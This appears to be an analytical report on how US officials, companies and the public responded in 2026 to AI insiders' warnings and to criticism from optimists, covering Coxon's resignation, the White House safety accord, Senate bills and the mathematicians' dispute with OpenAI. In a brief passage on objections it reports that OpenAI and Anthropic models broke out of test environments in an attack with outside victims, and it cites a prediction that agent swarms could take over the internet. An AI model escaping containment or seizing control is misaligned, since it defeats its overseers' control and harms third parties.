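Trump's allies had raised doubts about the resignation before he did. On 10 September Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the story had become more complicated. The same week, David Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested that the alarm was a "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, connected to the coming election and to competition from open-source AI. By 16 September Sacks was suggesting that someone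 had orchestrated the resignation itself.

### How much an insider's word is worth

Coxon's warning is a hard test of source discounting because the usual reasons to discount a critic don't apply to him. He knew the technology and had made a living improving it. He also left while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he seemed to be speaking against his own interest. How much he gave up is uncertain, however, because people who leave a technology company can often keep shares they have already earned, and a researcher with his experience could easily find other work.

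His colleagues' agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Warnings from several critics count fully as separate evidence only if the critics reached them independently, and people at one company read the same internal research and hear the same arguments. Suppose, to use an invented number, that one insider's warning should multiply the estimated odds of danger by 3. Three independent warnings should then multiply them by 27, but if the second and third insiders are only repeating what they learned from the first, the multiplier should still be 3. Officials have no good way to tell where between 3 and 27 the multiplier for a group of colleagues should fall.

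Insiders also know much more about some questions than about others. Hubinger is well placed to say whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, but his estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years depends on rival companies, governments and systems that don't exist yet.

Trump and his allies mostly argued about motives, describing the warning as regulatory capture, electioneering or the work of the effective altruism movement. They could instead have accepted the first claim and disputed the second.

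### Regulatory capture and the election

The suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Strict rules might also hold back open-source models, which compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and the Associated Press notes that sceptics have seen warnings about AI's threat to humanity as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Anthropic has also paid for political campaigning in favour of tighter rules.

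This charge fits Amodei and Altman better than it fits Coxon, who accused his employer of irresponsibility shortly before its share sale and then left the industry. He also denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", though he would presumably have done so either way. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence would make poor advertising, even for a company that markets itself as cautious.

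Trump himself weakened the charge that AI executives want rules in order to get rich by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Executives can't be seeking profit from rules that would ruin their companies. The two complaints are compatible only if the executives expect rules mild enough to hurt smaller rivals more than their own companies, and whether rules would do that depends on the wording of a bill.

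People who dismissed the warnings had commercial interests too. Share prices slipped on the morning of Trump's posts, because a slower build-out would reduce demand for chips and construction materials. That day Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of those chips, agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive.

The charge of electioneering relies mainly on timing. Coxon resigned eight weeks before the midterm elections, when AI had become a political liability for the president, and Sanders used the resignation immediately. The Democrats then won heavily. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, repeats the phrase "blue tidal wave".

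But the United States holds federal elections every second November, so anything that happens in September of an even year comes shortly before one. The concern inside the companies also predated the campaign season. In July, according to Johnston, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea of pacing development. Altman met Trump at a Republican convention in Dallas the week before the "hoax" posts, and a person familiar with the meeting told the Associated Press that Altman regularly talks to lawmakers of both parties. Republicans such as Hawley and Cruz were working on AI bills of their own.

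Sacks may be right that former Biden officials helped spread the warning, but politicians spread whatever helps them, and they would have done the same with an unplanned resignation.

### Effective altruism as a political label

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Many effective altruists later decided that advanced AI could bring great benefits or destroy humanity, and took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety.

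In mid-September 2026 a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, his under-secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous". The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a security risk, so it was not a neutral judge of the company.

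The label "effective altruist" turns Republicans against a speaker more than "AI researcher" does. About 70 per cent of effective altruists who answered a 2024 survey leaned left, and Forlini adds that some members have argued for open borders. A Republican who hears that a warning comes from this movement receives a partisan cue, even if the warning has nothing to do with immigration.

The movement's ties to Anthropic and to safety groups are real:

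- Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who funds research on threats to human survival, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested.
- Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has given money to many AI safety organisations and to Horizon's fellowships in Congress.
- Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.
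- Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the movement's best-known donors and later a convicted fraudster, put about $500 million into Anthropic in 2022.

These connections are a reason to give the warnings somewhat less weight. When a safety group, a congressional fellow and an Anthropic researcher all give the same warning, an official should ask whether they reached it separately or share a funder and a circle of friends. The movement can also make it easier to speak out, because an employee whose friends already fear extinction loses less by voicing that fear than one whose friends would think it mad.

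The connections don't show that the warning is false, or even that the movement caused the belief. People who already worry about AI have a reason to join a movement that works on it. Effective altruists also helped to build the companies that Coxon criticised, so the movement includes people on both sides of his complaint. The label doesn't fit Steve Bannon or Josh Hawley, who share some of the movement's concern about AI but don't share its philosophy.

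### Johnston's study of the attacks

Johnston tried to find out who was promoting these charges on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that repeated the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary.

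All of these arguments had long been circulating, and each spiked after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Johnston linked many of the most active accounts to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that oppose regulation, including Leading the Future. The White House itself reposted the Pentagon's slogan. But other prominent accounts had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

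Johnston is an AI safety advocate, not a neutral researcher, and his method limits what his results can show. He searched for keywords that matched the attacks, so his sample was bound to consist of accounts that made them. To show that the industry was behind the backlash, he would also need to know how common industry ties are among accounts that discuss AI policy but did not join in. Finding ties in half of his sample, for example, would mean little if half of all accounts that discuss AI policy had them too.

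The timing does not prove coordination either. People who already disliked AI safety groups had a reason to post about them that week, when many others were doing so. Posts supporting Coxon also surged that week, and the same reasoning would make them evidence for Sacks's "psyop". Better evidence of coordination would be payments, instructions or drafts that passed between the accounts before they posted.

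Johnston accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, and that people should treat any powerful interest group sceptically. His best-supported conclusion is only that many of the people who accused the safety groups of running a paid campaign had money or jobs at stake themselves.

### Objections to the warning itself

Opponents of new rules also had arguments that didn't depend on anyone's motives. The president mainly argued that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Coxon had described the same reasoning inside the companies, where researchers keep working because they expect a rival to go faster. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the danger Coxon feared might arrive anyway, under a government that American voters can't influence. Altman's answer was to seek international coordination, but nobody yet knows whether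 China would agree to it or keep its word.

The strength of this objection depends on how a rule would work, though opponents often spoke as if every proposal were a pause. A requirement to test models before release might shorten the American lead by a few weeks, while Sanders's proposed pause could eliminate it.

Others doubted the evidence, because company leaders had often expected AI to advance faster than it did. Amodei's new prediction has a deadline, so by September 2027 officials will be able to judge whether a swarm of agents could have taken over the internet. They can't test Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction this way, because humanity's survival would be consistent with both that estimate and an estimate of zero.

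The July attack is much better evidence, because it had victims outside the company responsible for it. About a week apart, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own. An official could dismiss everything Coxon believed about the end of the decade and still conclude that the companies had trouble containing their models.

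Trump seemed to accept part of this. In the same series of posts, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that the danger was not entirely a hoax. His posts make more sense as an argument about who should control AI companies than as a denial that the companies need to be controlled.

### What Washington did next

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, the White House reached a safety agreement with the companies whose leaders Trump had mocked. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is not enforced by law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,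 reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The same day, the president signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration rejected the insiders' fears but adopted their most ambitious word for the technology.

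After the agreement, the administration announced a new task force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence would lead it, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. In December the task force and the companies set deadlines for the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) describes as non-binding. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January.

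The administration had been moving towards voluntary oversight before Coxon resigned. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. The accord extended that approach and made it more visible. It may also have suited the president politically, because he could reassure voters before the election without admitting that the people he had attacked were right. Or his officials may have thought the July attack was serious and the talk of extinction was nonsense.

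The resignation drew attention in the Senate but did not lead to a law. By mid-September the negotiators were considering a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains that this proposal would let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

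The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, behind one bill. But Cruz told Everett and Gold on 29 September that the two parties still had no agreement and that he was frustrated (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). He and Klobuchar ruled out any committee action before the election.

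Trump's opposition probably made agreement harder. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) named it as an obstacle the day after his posts. But his opposition can't be the whole explanation, because the negotiators were already disagreeing on 11 September, three days before he called the danger a hoax.

By December members of Congress were proposing stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, which is close to what Amodei had asked for. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

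| Body | Before the resignation | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | A voluntary testing framework, finished in August and not published | A non-binding public accord with six companies, with outside auditors due by 31 December |
| House of Representatives | A bipartisan proposal in June to override state AI laws for three years | Two bills that leave stronger state laws in place, one of them bipartisan |
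| Senate | Bipartisan talks on a safety bill | Those talks had stalled in September; one Democratic bill proposed licences for advanced models |

Kelley (2026) describes the June proposal in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Hashim and colleagues call the change on state laws a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. But the Senate draft still overrode state laws a week after Coxon resigned, so his warning did not change that position immediately. Democrats won the election between that draft and the December bills, and most of the new bills' sponsors are Democrats.

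The accord may also have more force than its critics expect. WilmerHale predicts more congressional oversight in 2027. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that promises an audit and doesn't carry it out could have to explain why to all three.

### What the public made of it

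The resignation clearly made more people think about AI. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, which suggests that the issue's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year, though this doesn't show whether people's beliefs about AI changed.

Evidence of a change in belief is weaker. Forlini suggests that concern grew after the administration began its attacks, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But a single poll can't show growth. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. The questions differ, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but the earlier one shows that a majority were already worried three years before Coxon resigned.

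The attacks on the messengers did not noticeably reassure the public as a whole, but they may have reassured the people they were aimed at. If belief in the danger had fallen by 10 points among Republicans and risen by 10 among an equal number of Democrats, the national figure would not have changed. Pollsters could detect this only if they had asked the same question before and after 14 September and reported the answers by party.

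Officials and voters also responded to different things. The senators' negotiations and the White House's testing framework were under way before most voters had heard of Coxon. In September, voters gained a reason to ask candidates about AI, which gave the candidates a reason to have an answer.

### Earlier resignations

Other insiders had left with warnings before Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left the same week but did not publicly criticise the company's safety work at the time.

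Congress did not ignore insiders entirely, although The News International reported that it ignored all three men. William Saunders, who also left OpenAI in 2024, testified before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee later that year. But no federal law on frontier AI followed, and no president attacked Leike personally.

Leike's warning was less clearly against his own interest, because he joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, within two weeks. Coxon did not move to a competitor, colleagues still at the company supported him, and his former chief executive called for a slowdown four days later. Any of these differences could explain why Coxon's warning spread further.

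The evidence had also changed. Leike complained about priorities and resources inside OpenAI, which no legislator could inspect. By the time Coxon resigned, legislators could point to the attack on Hugging Face. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee to take up a House AI bill in September and add rules on containing models. He was responding to the attack, and Coxon still worked at Anthropic at the time.

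## Optimists who criticise AI companies

Officials who found Coxon's fear of extinction far-fetched could dismiss him as a doomer. It is harder to dismiss an optimist that way, because optimists want the technology to succeed. But there are few cases with both a dated complaint in the optimist's own words and a record of what happened next. In some of those cases, a company rather than a government had to respond.

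### Andrew Ng on large companies and open models

Andrew Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and, according to Business Insider, once taught Sam Altman. In 2023 he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* also quotes him calling that fear a weapon for lobbyists.

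In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a November letter to his readers, Ng (2023) asked governments to regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses AI, instead of the underlying models. He wrote that he and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, had both drawn this distinction. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its own open models, so he was defending his employer's strategy. Ng did not attribute the accusation of scaremongering to LeCun.

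Ng's letter included no evidence of what the companies privately believed. He also accused some non-profits and individuals of exaggerating the risks. An official who welcomed the letter might have liked its criticism of large companies or been glad of a reason to ignore people who warn about the risks.

Ng was speaking that week at international meetings in San Francisco and had talked to senior American officials. He sensed that few of the officials considered extinction a realistic risk, and wrote that the topic tended to make them roll their eyes. He thought the European Union took the risk more seriously. Its draft AI Act would have placed what he called onerous reporting requirements on developers of large general-purpose models.

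Each government later acted much in line with its existing views. The US Commerce Department's report of July 2024 advised against restricting open models for the time being, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 encouraged them. The EU adopted its act in 2024 and kept duties for developers of general-purpose models, though it exempted many open-source models from some of them. Ng's argument applied equally to both governments, so it can't alone explain why the Americans came closer to what he wanted. Others were also making the same case. France and Germany, which both had young AI companies, had objected to the European rules that same week.

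Ng also had money at stake. He ended his letter by promoting a course made with WhyLabs, which his investment firm, AI Fund, partly owned. Start-ups that build applications benefit from free models. But Ng also asked for good regulation of applications, which could have made business harder for those start-ups, so self-interest doesn't explain his whole position.

### Joshua Achiam on his employer's subpoenas

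Joshua Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017. By 2025 he was its head of mission alignment, responsible for promoting the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. He believed AI could bring peace and unprecedented prosperity. On 10 October 2025 he publicly criticised OpenAI's treatment of some small non-profits.

OpenAI subpoenaed documents from groups outside the case while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported at least seven recipients, all critics of the company. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. According to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit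 that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025), Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating the bill.

Achiam replied to Calvin on X that "this doesn't seem great", and said he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He thought OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even seemed to be targeting "the little guy", and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He took no position on SB 53, defended OpenAI's right to take part in debates about regulation, and praised his colleagues' compassion.

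Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a routine step. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wanted to know whether a competitor was funding it. He published the list of demands to show that they were really about Musk. Many of the items, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*, do concern Musk, but one asked for all documents "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they mentioned him. Kwon replied that this was standard language, which lawyers on each side then narrow by negotiation.

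Michael Page, a former litigator, thought the demands were highly unusual. He pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that three other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in the case. All four had campaigned against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Page had worked at OpenAI and later joined that campaign, so he was not neutral either, but anyone could check his claims against the court record.

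Other AI enthusiasts joined the criticism. Jeremy Howard, whom Mowshowitz calls no friend to AI safety advocates, told Kwon that the published text did not support his account. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation called the tactics disturbing and said they strengthened the case for transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

These objections had no visible effect on the company. Achiam had hoped for better because in 2024, after departing employee Daniel Kokotajlo spoke out, OpenAI dropped contract terms that discouraged people who left from criticising it. This time Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts. The court's period for gathering evidence had closed, so OpenAI had no demands left to withdraw, but it could still have apologised. Later that month it completed the restructuring, which was not a defeat for Achiam because he had not opposed it. The Chronicle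 of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons that leaders of other non-profits were still uneasy months later.

Officials had little to decide by the time Achiam spoke. Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed SB 53, and according to Calvin, a magistrate judge had rebuked OpenAI for how it was gathering evidence.

### Mathematicians who accept AI's power

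On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

The medallists accepted that language models could now solve major open problems. They objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks to compete over whose model is best. They explained that a famous mathematical problem is valuable mainly because solving it has usually required new ideas that other people can study and reuse. When a company rushes out an answer without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work, mathematicians find out that a statement is true but understand little more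 than before.

Someone can accept that AI is powerful without being an optimist. The medallists thought AI could enhance mathematics or destroy much of what makes it worthwhile, depending largely on what the people who control it decide. One of them, Terence Tao, had been an optimist for years. He appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI in May 2026, but by September he was calling it "that infamous advertisement", according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. He now thought companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

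Other mathematicians had complained earlier. In June the International Mathematical Union endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which called for action on the use of AI in research. One of its co-authors, Michael Harris of Columbia University, said that the companies were using mathematics to attract investment in "a competition to the death", quoted in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI approached mathematicians about an advisory board in response to the September declaration. This may have been because the medallists were famous, or because the solution of Navier–Stokes had made the complaint far more urgent.

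OpenAI asked several mathematicians to set up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group of nine unpaid members, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Only one member, Martin Hairer, was among the 25 medallists who issued the declaration. Another, Timothy Gowers, had explained publicly why he did not sign it.

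Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that he thought AI companies might ignore the group or use its statements as publicity. He joined partly because he worried that a refusal would let OpenAI discredit mathematicians' argument by portraying them as "out of touch luddites". Salvaggio describes critics being discredited in a similar way in policy meetings.

The group had an immediate problem to deal with. In OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company reported that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, and it wanted advice on how to release the results. AGMAI surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. The recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) open by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside scientists cannot use. For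 results that companies produce anyway, the group asked them to:

- search the literature and cite earlier work, even if the model rediscovered an idea independently;
- put the proofs in scholarly repositories that no AI company controls;
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- say how many problems of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve;
- pay for mathematicians to study the results, through existing non-profits that decide how to spend the money.

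A week later OpenAI released more than 700 files. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), a new group of mathematicians opposed to the companies' approach, accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request. The release alone does not fully support that accusation, because OpenAI had reported many of these results before AGMAI asked it to stop. AGMAI had also asked companies to release significant results as soon as they could do so responsibly. On 16 October, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported a donation that resembles AGMAI's request for funding.

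The declaration also met with disagreement on its merits. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept some proofs that run to thousands of pages and that no individual can fully absorb, and he thought communities of mathematicians could learn to interpret AI's proofs too. Nguyen works for one of the companies in the race, but his argument is about the history of mathematics and doesn't depend on his motives.

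The medallists appealed to mathematicians, companies and society in general, but did not ask legislators for anything specific. Their case shows how a company treats distinguished critics, but it is weak evidence of how Congress would treat them.

### Dean Ball's move to OpenAI

Dean Ball helped write the White House's AI Action Plan in 2025 as a senior technology adviser there. In June 2026, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new OpenAI team working on frontier AI policy and the company's internal governance. Axios called him a vocal critic of the industry and the government, but did not identify any company practice, such as lobbying, that he had criticised.

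The appointment gave people a reason to question that independence. The Next Web (2026) commented that writing the rules becomes harder to distinguish from benefiting from them when the architect of the government's AI plan joins the most valuable AI company, though it also said Ball was "no industry cheerleader". In August the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) profiled him under his new OpenAI title. The watchdog might have included him anyway for his work in the White House, so the timing is only weak evidence that the new job made him a target.

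By contrast, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), from his former colleagues at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the move good news for American leadership in AI and said that Ball would keep a post at the think tank. Readers of his future work there will have to remember that he also works for OpenAI, which has a stake in the subject.

Officials now have reason to give less weight to Ball's praise of OpenAI and more to any public criticism of it, because criticising it would go against his own interests. Kwon, who had defended the subpoenas, said when welcoming Ball, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing." But Ball may now express those disagreements in meetings, where legislators can't hear them.

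Ball, a former Trump official, has also criticised the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic under Trump. This shows that he was willing to contradict his political allies, but it isn't evidence of how officials respond when an optimist criticises a company, because he was criticising the government and a company stood to gain.

### What criticism can cost an optimist

Optimists often work for AI companies, take money from them or collaborate with their researchers, so they have more to lose than critics who never had such ties. Achiam said openly that he might be risking his career. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that about four months later, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Lü's *OpenAI's chief futurist announces his departure* (2026), published by the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes the new role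 as a nominal post without his earlier power to review products before launch.

Achiam announced in July 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after almost nine years. He gave no specific reason, and said he could pursue the same mission outside the leading companies. These reports do not link his change of job to his criticism. OpenAI was also moving other safety staff into its business units, which could explain why it closed his team. Even so, a colleague considering speaking up would have noticed what happened to him.

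Companies can also withdraw support from institutions. *OpenAI's feud with mathematicians escalates* (Sizov, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology on 10 September 2026, after researchers there criticised the company. In the same week, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit a co-author from Anthropic on an important result. He also asked whether OpenAI had used his work with Codex, its programming tool, to produce its own proof. Researchers who depend on these tools may hesitate to make such accusations.

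Critics who cooperate with companies can lose standing among other critics too. After OpenAI's October release, AHM urged mathematicians to stop working with the company and complained that OpenAI claimed legitimacy from AGMAI. Hairer had expected that whatever the group advised would upset a sizeable part of the profession. One reader told him that OpenAI could simply have hired mathematicians if it had wanted to follow academic standards. Tao had received milder criticism in June, when a fellow mathematician called him very generous but thought it unhealthy for people to rely on him so much.

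These penalties make optimists criticise less often. In the earlier worked example, if fear led the optimist to withhold half of all criticisms, each remaining one would be as informative as before, but the optimist would identify only 60 of the 300 harmful moves instead of 120. Officials who act only after an optimist complains are relying on people whom the companies can punish.

### Surprise, politics or a convenient demand

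An optimist might get a good reception because the criticism is surprising, because the critic shares the politics of those in power, or because the demand suits the people who have to grant it. The results vary more with the demand than with how surprising the critic was:

| Demand | Who had to decide | Was the critic unexpected? | Was it easy to grant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng: leave open models unrestricted | US government | Partly | Yes, it required no new law | Granted, at least for the time being |
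| Ng: drop reporting duties on model developers | European Union | Partly | No, the duties were already in the draft | Exemptions for many open models |
| Achiam: do not intimidate small critics | OpenAI | Yes | Fairly | No visible change |
| AGMAI: pay for mathematicians to study AI's proofs | OpenAI | No | Yes, for a company of its size | A pledge of $5 million |
| AGMAI: stop testing advanced problems on private models | OpenAI | No | No, it would mean leaving the race | Ignored, according to AHM |

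Achiam is the best example of a surprising critic, since his job was to promote the company's mission. His thread drew attention and praise, including from Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, but the company did not change its position. Tao's change of mind was also surprising, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the reputations of 24 other medallists and the signatures of nearly 8,000 mathematicians who had endorsed the declaration by 22 September.

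Shared politics can't explain Ng's success in the United States, because a Democratic administration declined to restrict open models and a Republican one then encouraged them. Hammond, whose think tank has close links to Republicans, argued that the subpoenas strengthened the case for new rules, but Congress did not pass any. Despite Ball's ties to the administration, the Pentagon's leaders remained hostile to Anthropic's circle, as their attacks on effective altruism in September 2026 showed. These cases do not rule out that party affects how policymakers receive criticism.

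AGMAI's requests are the best evidence that what critics ask for affects how a company responds. The same nine people made all of them to OpenAI in one document, so differences in the critics' reputation or politics cannot explain why the company offered money but, by AHM's account, did not stop. The evidence is weaker because the donation came with no statement that it followed the group's advice, and OpenAI might have wanted to improve its image anyway.

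This explanation becomes circular if a demand counts as convenient only because officials later accepted it. In Ng's case, the evidence is independent, because he described the officials' doubts about extinction in November 2023, eight months before the Commerce Department published its advice. Achiam's case fits less well. An apology to a group with three employees would have cost OpenAI little money, though its lawyers may have worried about admitting a mistake during a lawsuit.

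Optimists may still do better with policymakers mainly because they ask for less. Ng asked American officials not to make a rule, while a risk critic who wants a licensing system needs a majority in Congress.

### Why memorable cases mislead

These critics are famous, and people remember a complaint more easily when action followed it. Suppose optimists make 100 complaints about AI companies and get results from 10. If journalists write about 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, anyone who collects cases from the news would find 18 complaints and conclude that half of all complaints work, when the true rate is one in ten.

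Journalists are more likely to report a complaint when it comes from an unexpected person. Achiam's words were news because he worked at OpenAI. An outside critic who wrote the same thing that day might have attracted no coverage, even if officials would have given both opinions equal weight. A collection of news stories will therefore include many surprising critics, whether or not surprise influences policymakers.

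The set also leaves out optimists who succeed in private. Those with good access can persuade a company or an official, and neither has a reason to publish the conversation. Ng's description of officials rolling their eyes is a rare account of such meetings, and it comes from the critic himself. Other optimists may have kept their complaints to themselves because they thought speaking was too risky.

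Which examples count also depends on what the optimists were criticising. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who is optimistic about AI and has advised California's governor, is a famous example of an influential optimist, but she is best known in this debate for opposing a bill rather than for criticising a company. Counting her would make optimists look more successful without showing that officials listen to optimists' criticism of the industry. Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing the optimists first, for example everyone a committee invited to testify in a given year, and then following every complaint they made about a company, including those that nobody answered.

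## Bills compared: which critics changed the outcome?

In 2024 Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 she co-led an expert group whose advice shaped another such bill, SB 53, which he signed. Both decisions seem to reflect the influence of Li, an optimist, but SB 53 also required much less of the companies. Between the two decisions, the US Senate voted on whether to restrict state AI laws, and Republicans who distrust the industry took much of the credit for the result. All three outcomes also have simpler possible explanations, including lobbying, angry constituents and the wording of the bills.

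### SB 1047 and its opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Gluck writes in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) that the bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction.

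Risk critics, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, supported the bill. Mowshowitz thought it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, opposed it. CalChamber called safety rules critical but said the ones in this bill would stifle innovation.

Li, Ng and LeCun also opposed the bill. Li argued that it would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers. She was not neutral, because she had recently co-founded an AI start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. The optimists and the largest companies both wanted the bill to fail.

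Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House of Representatives, criticised it publicly.

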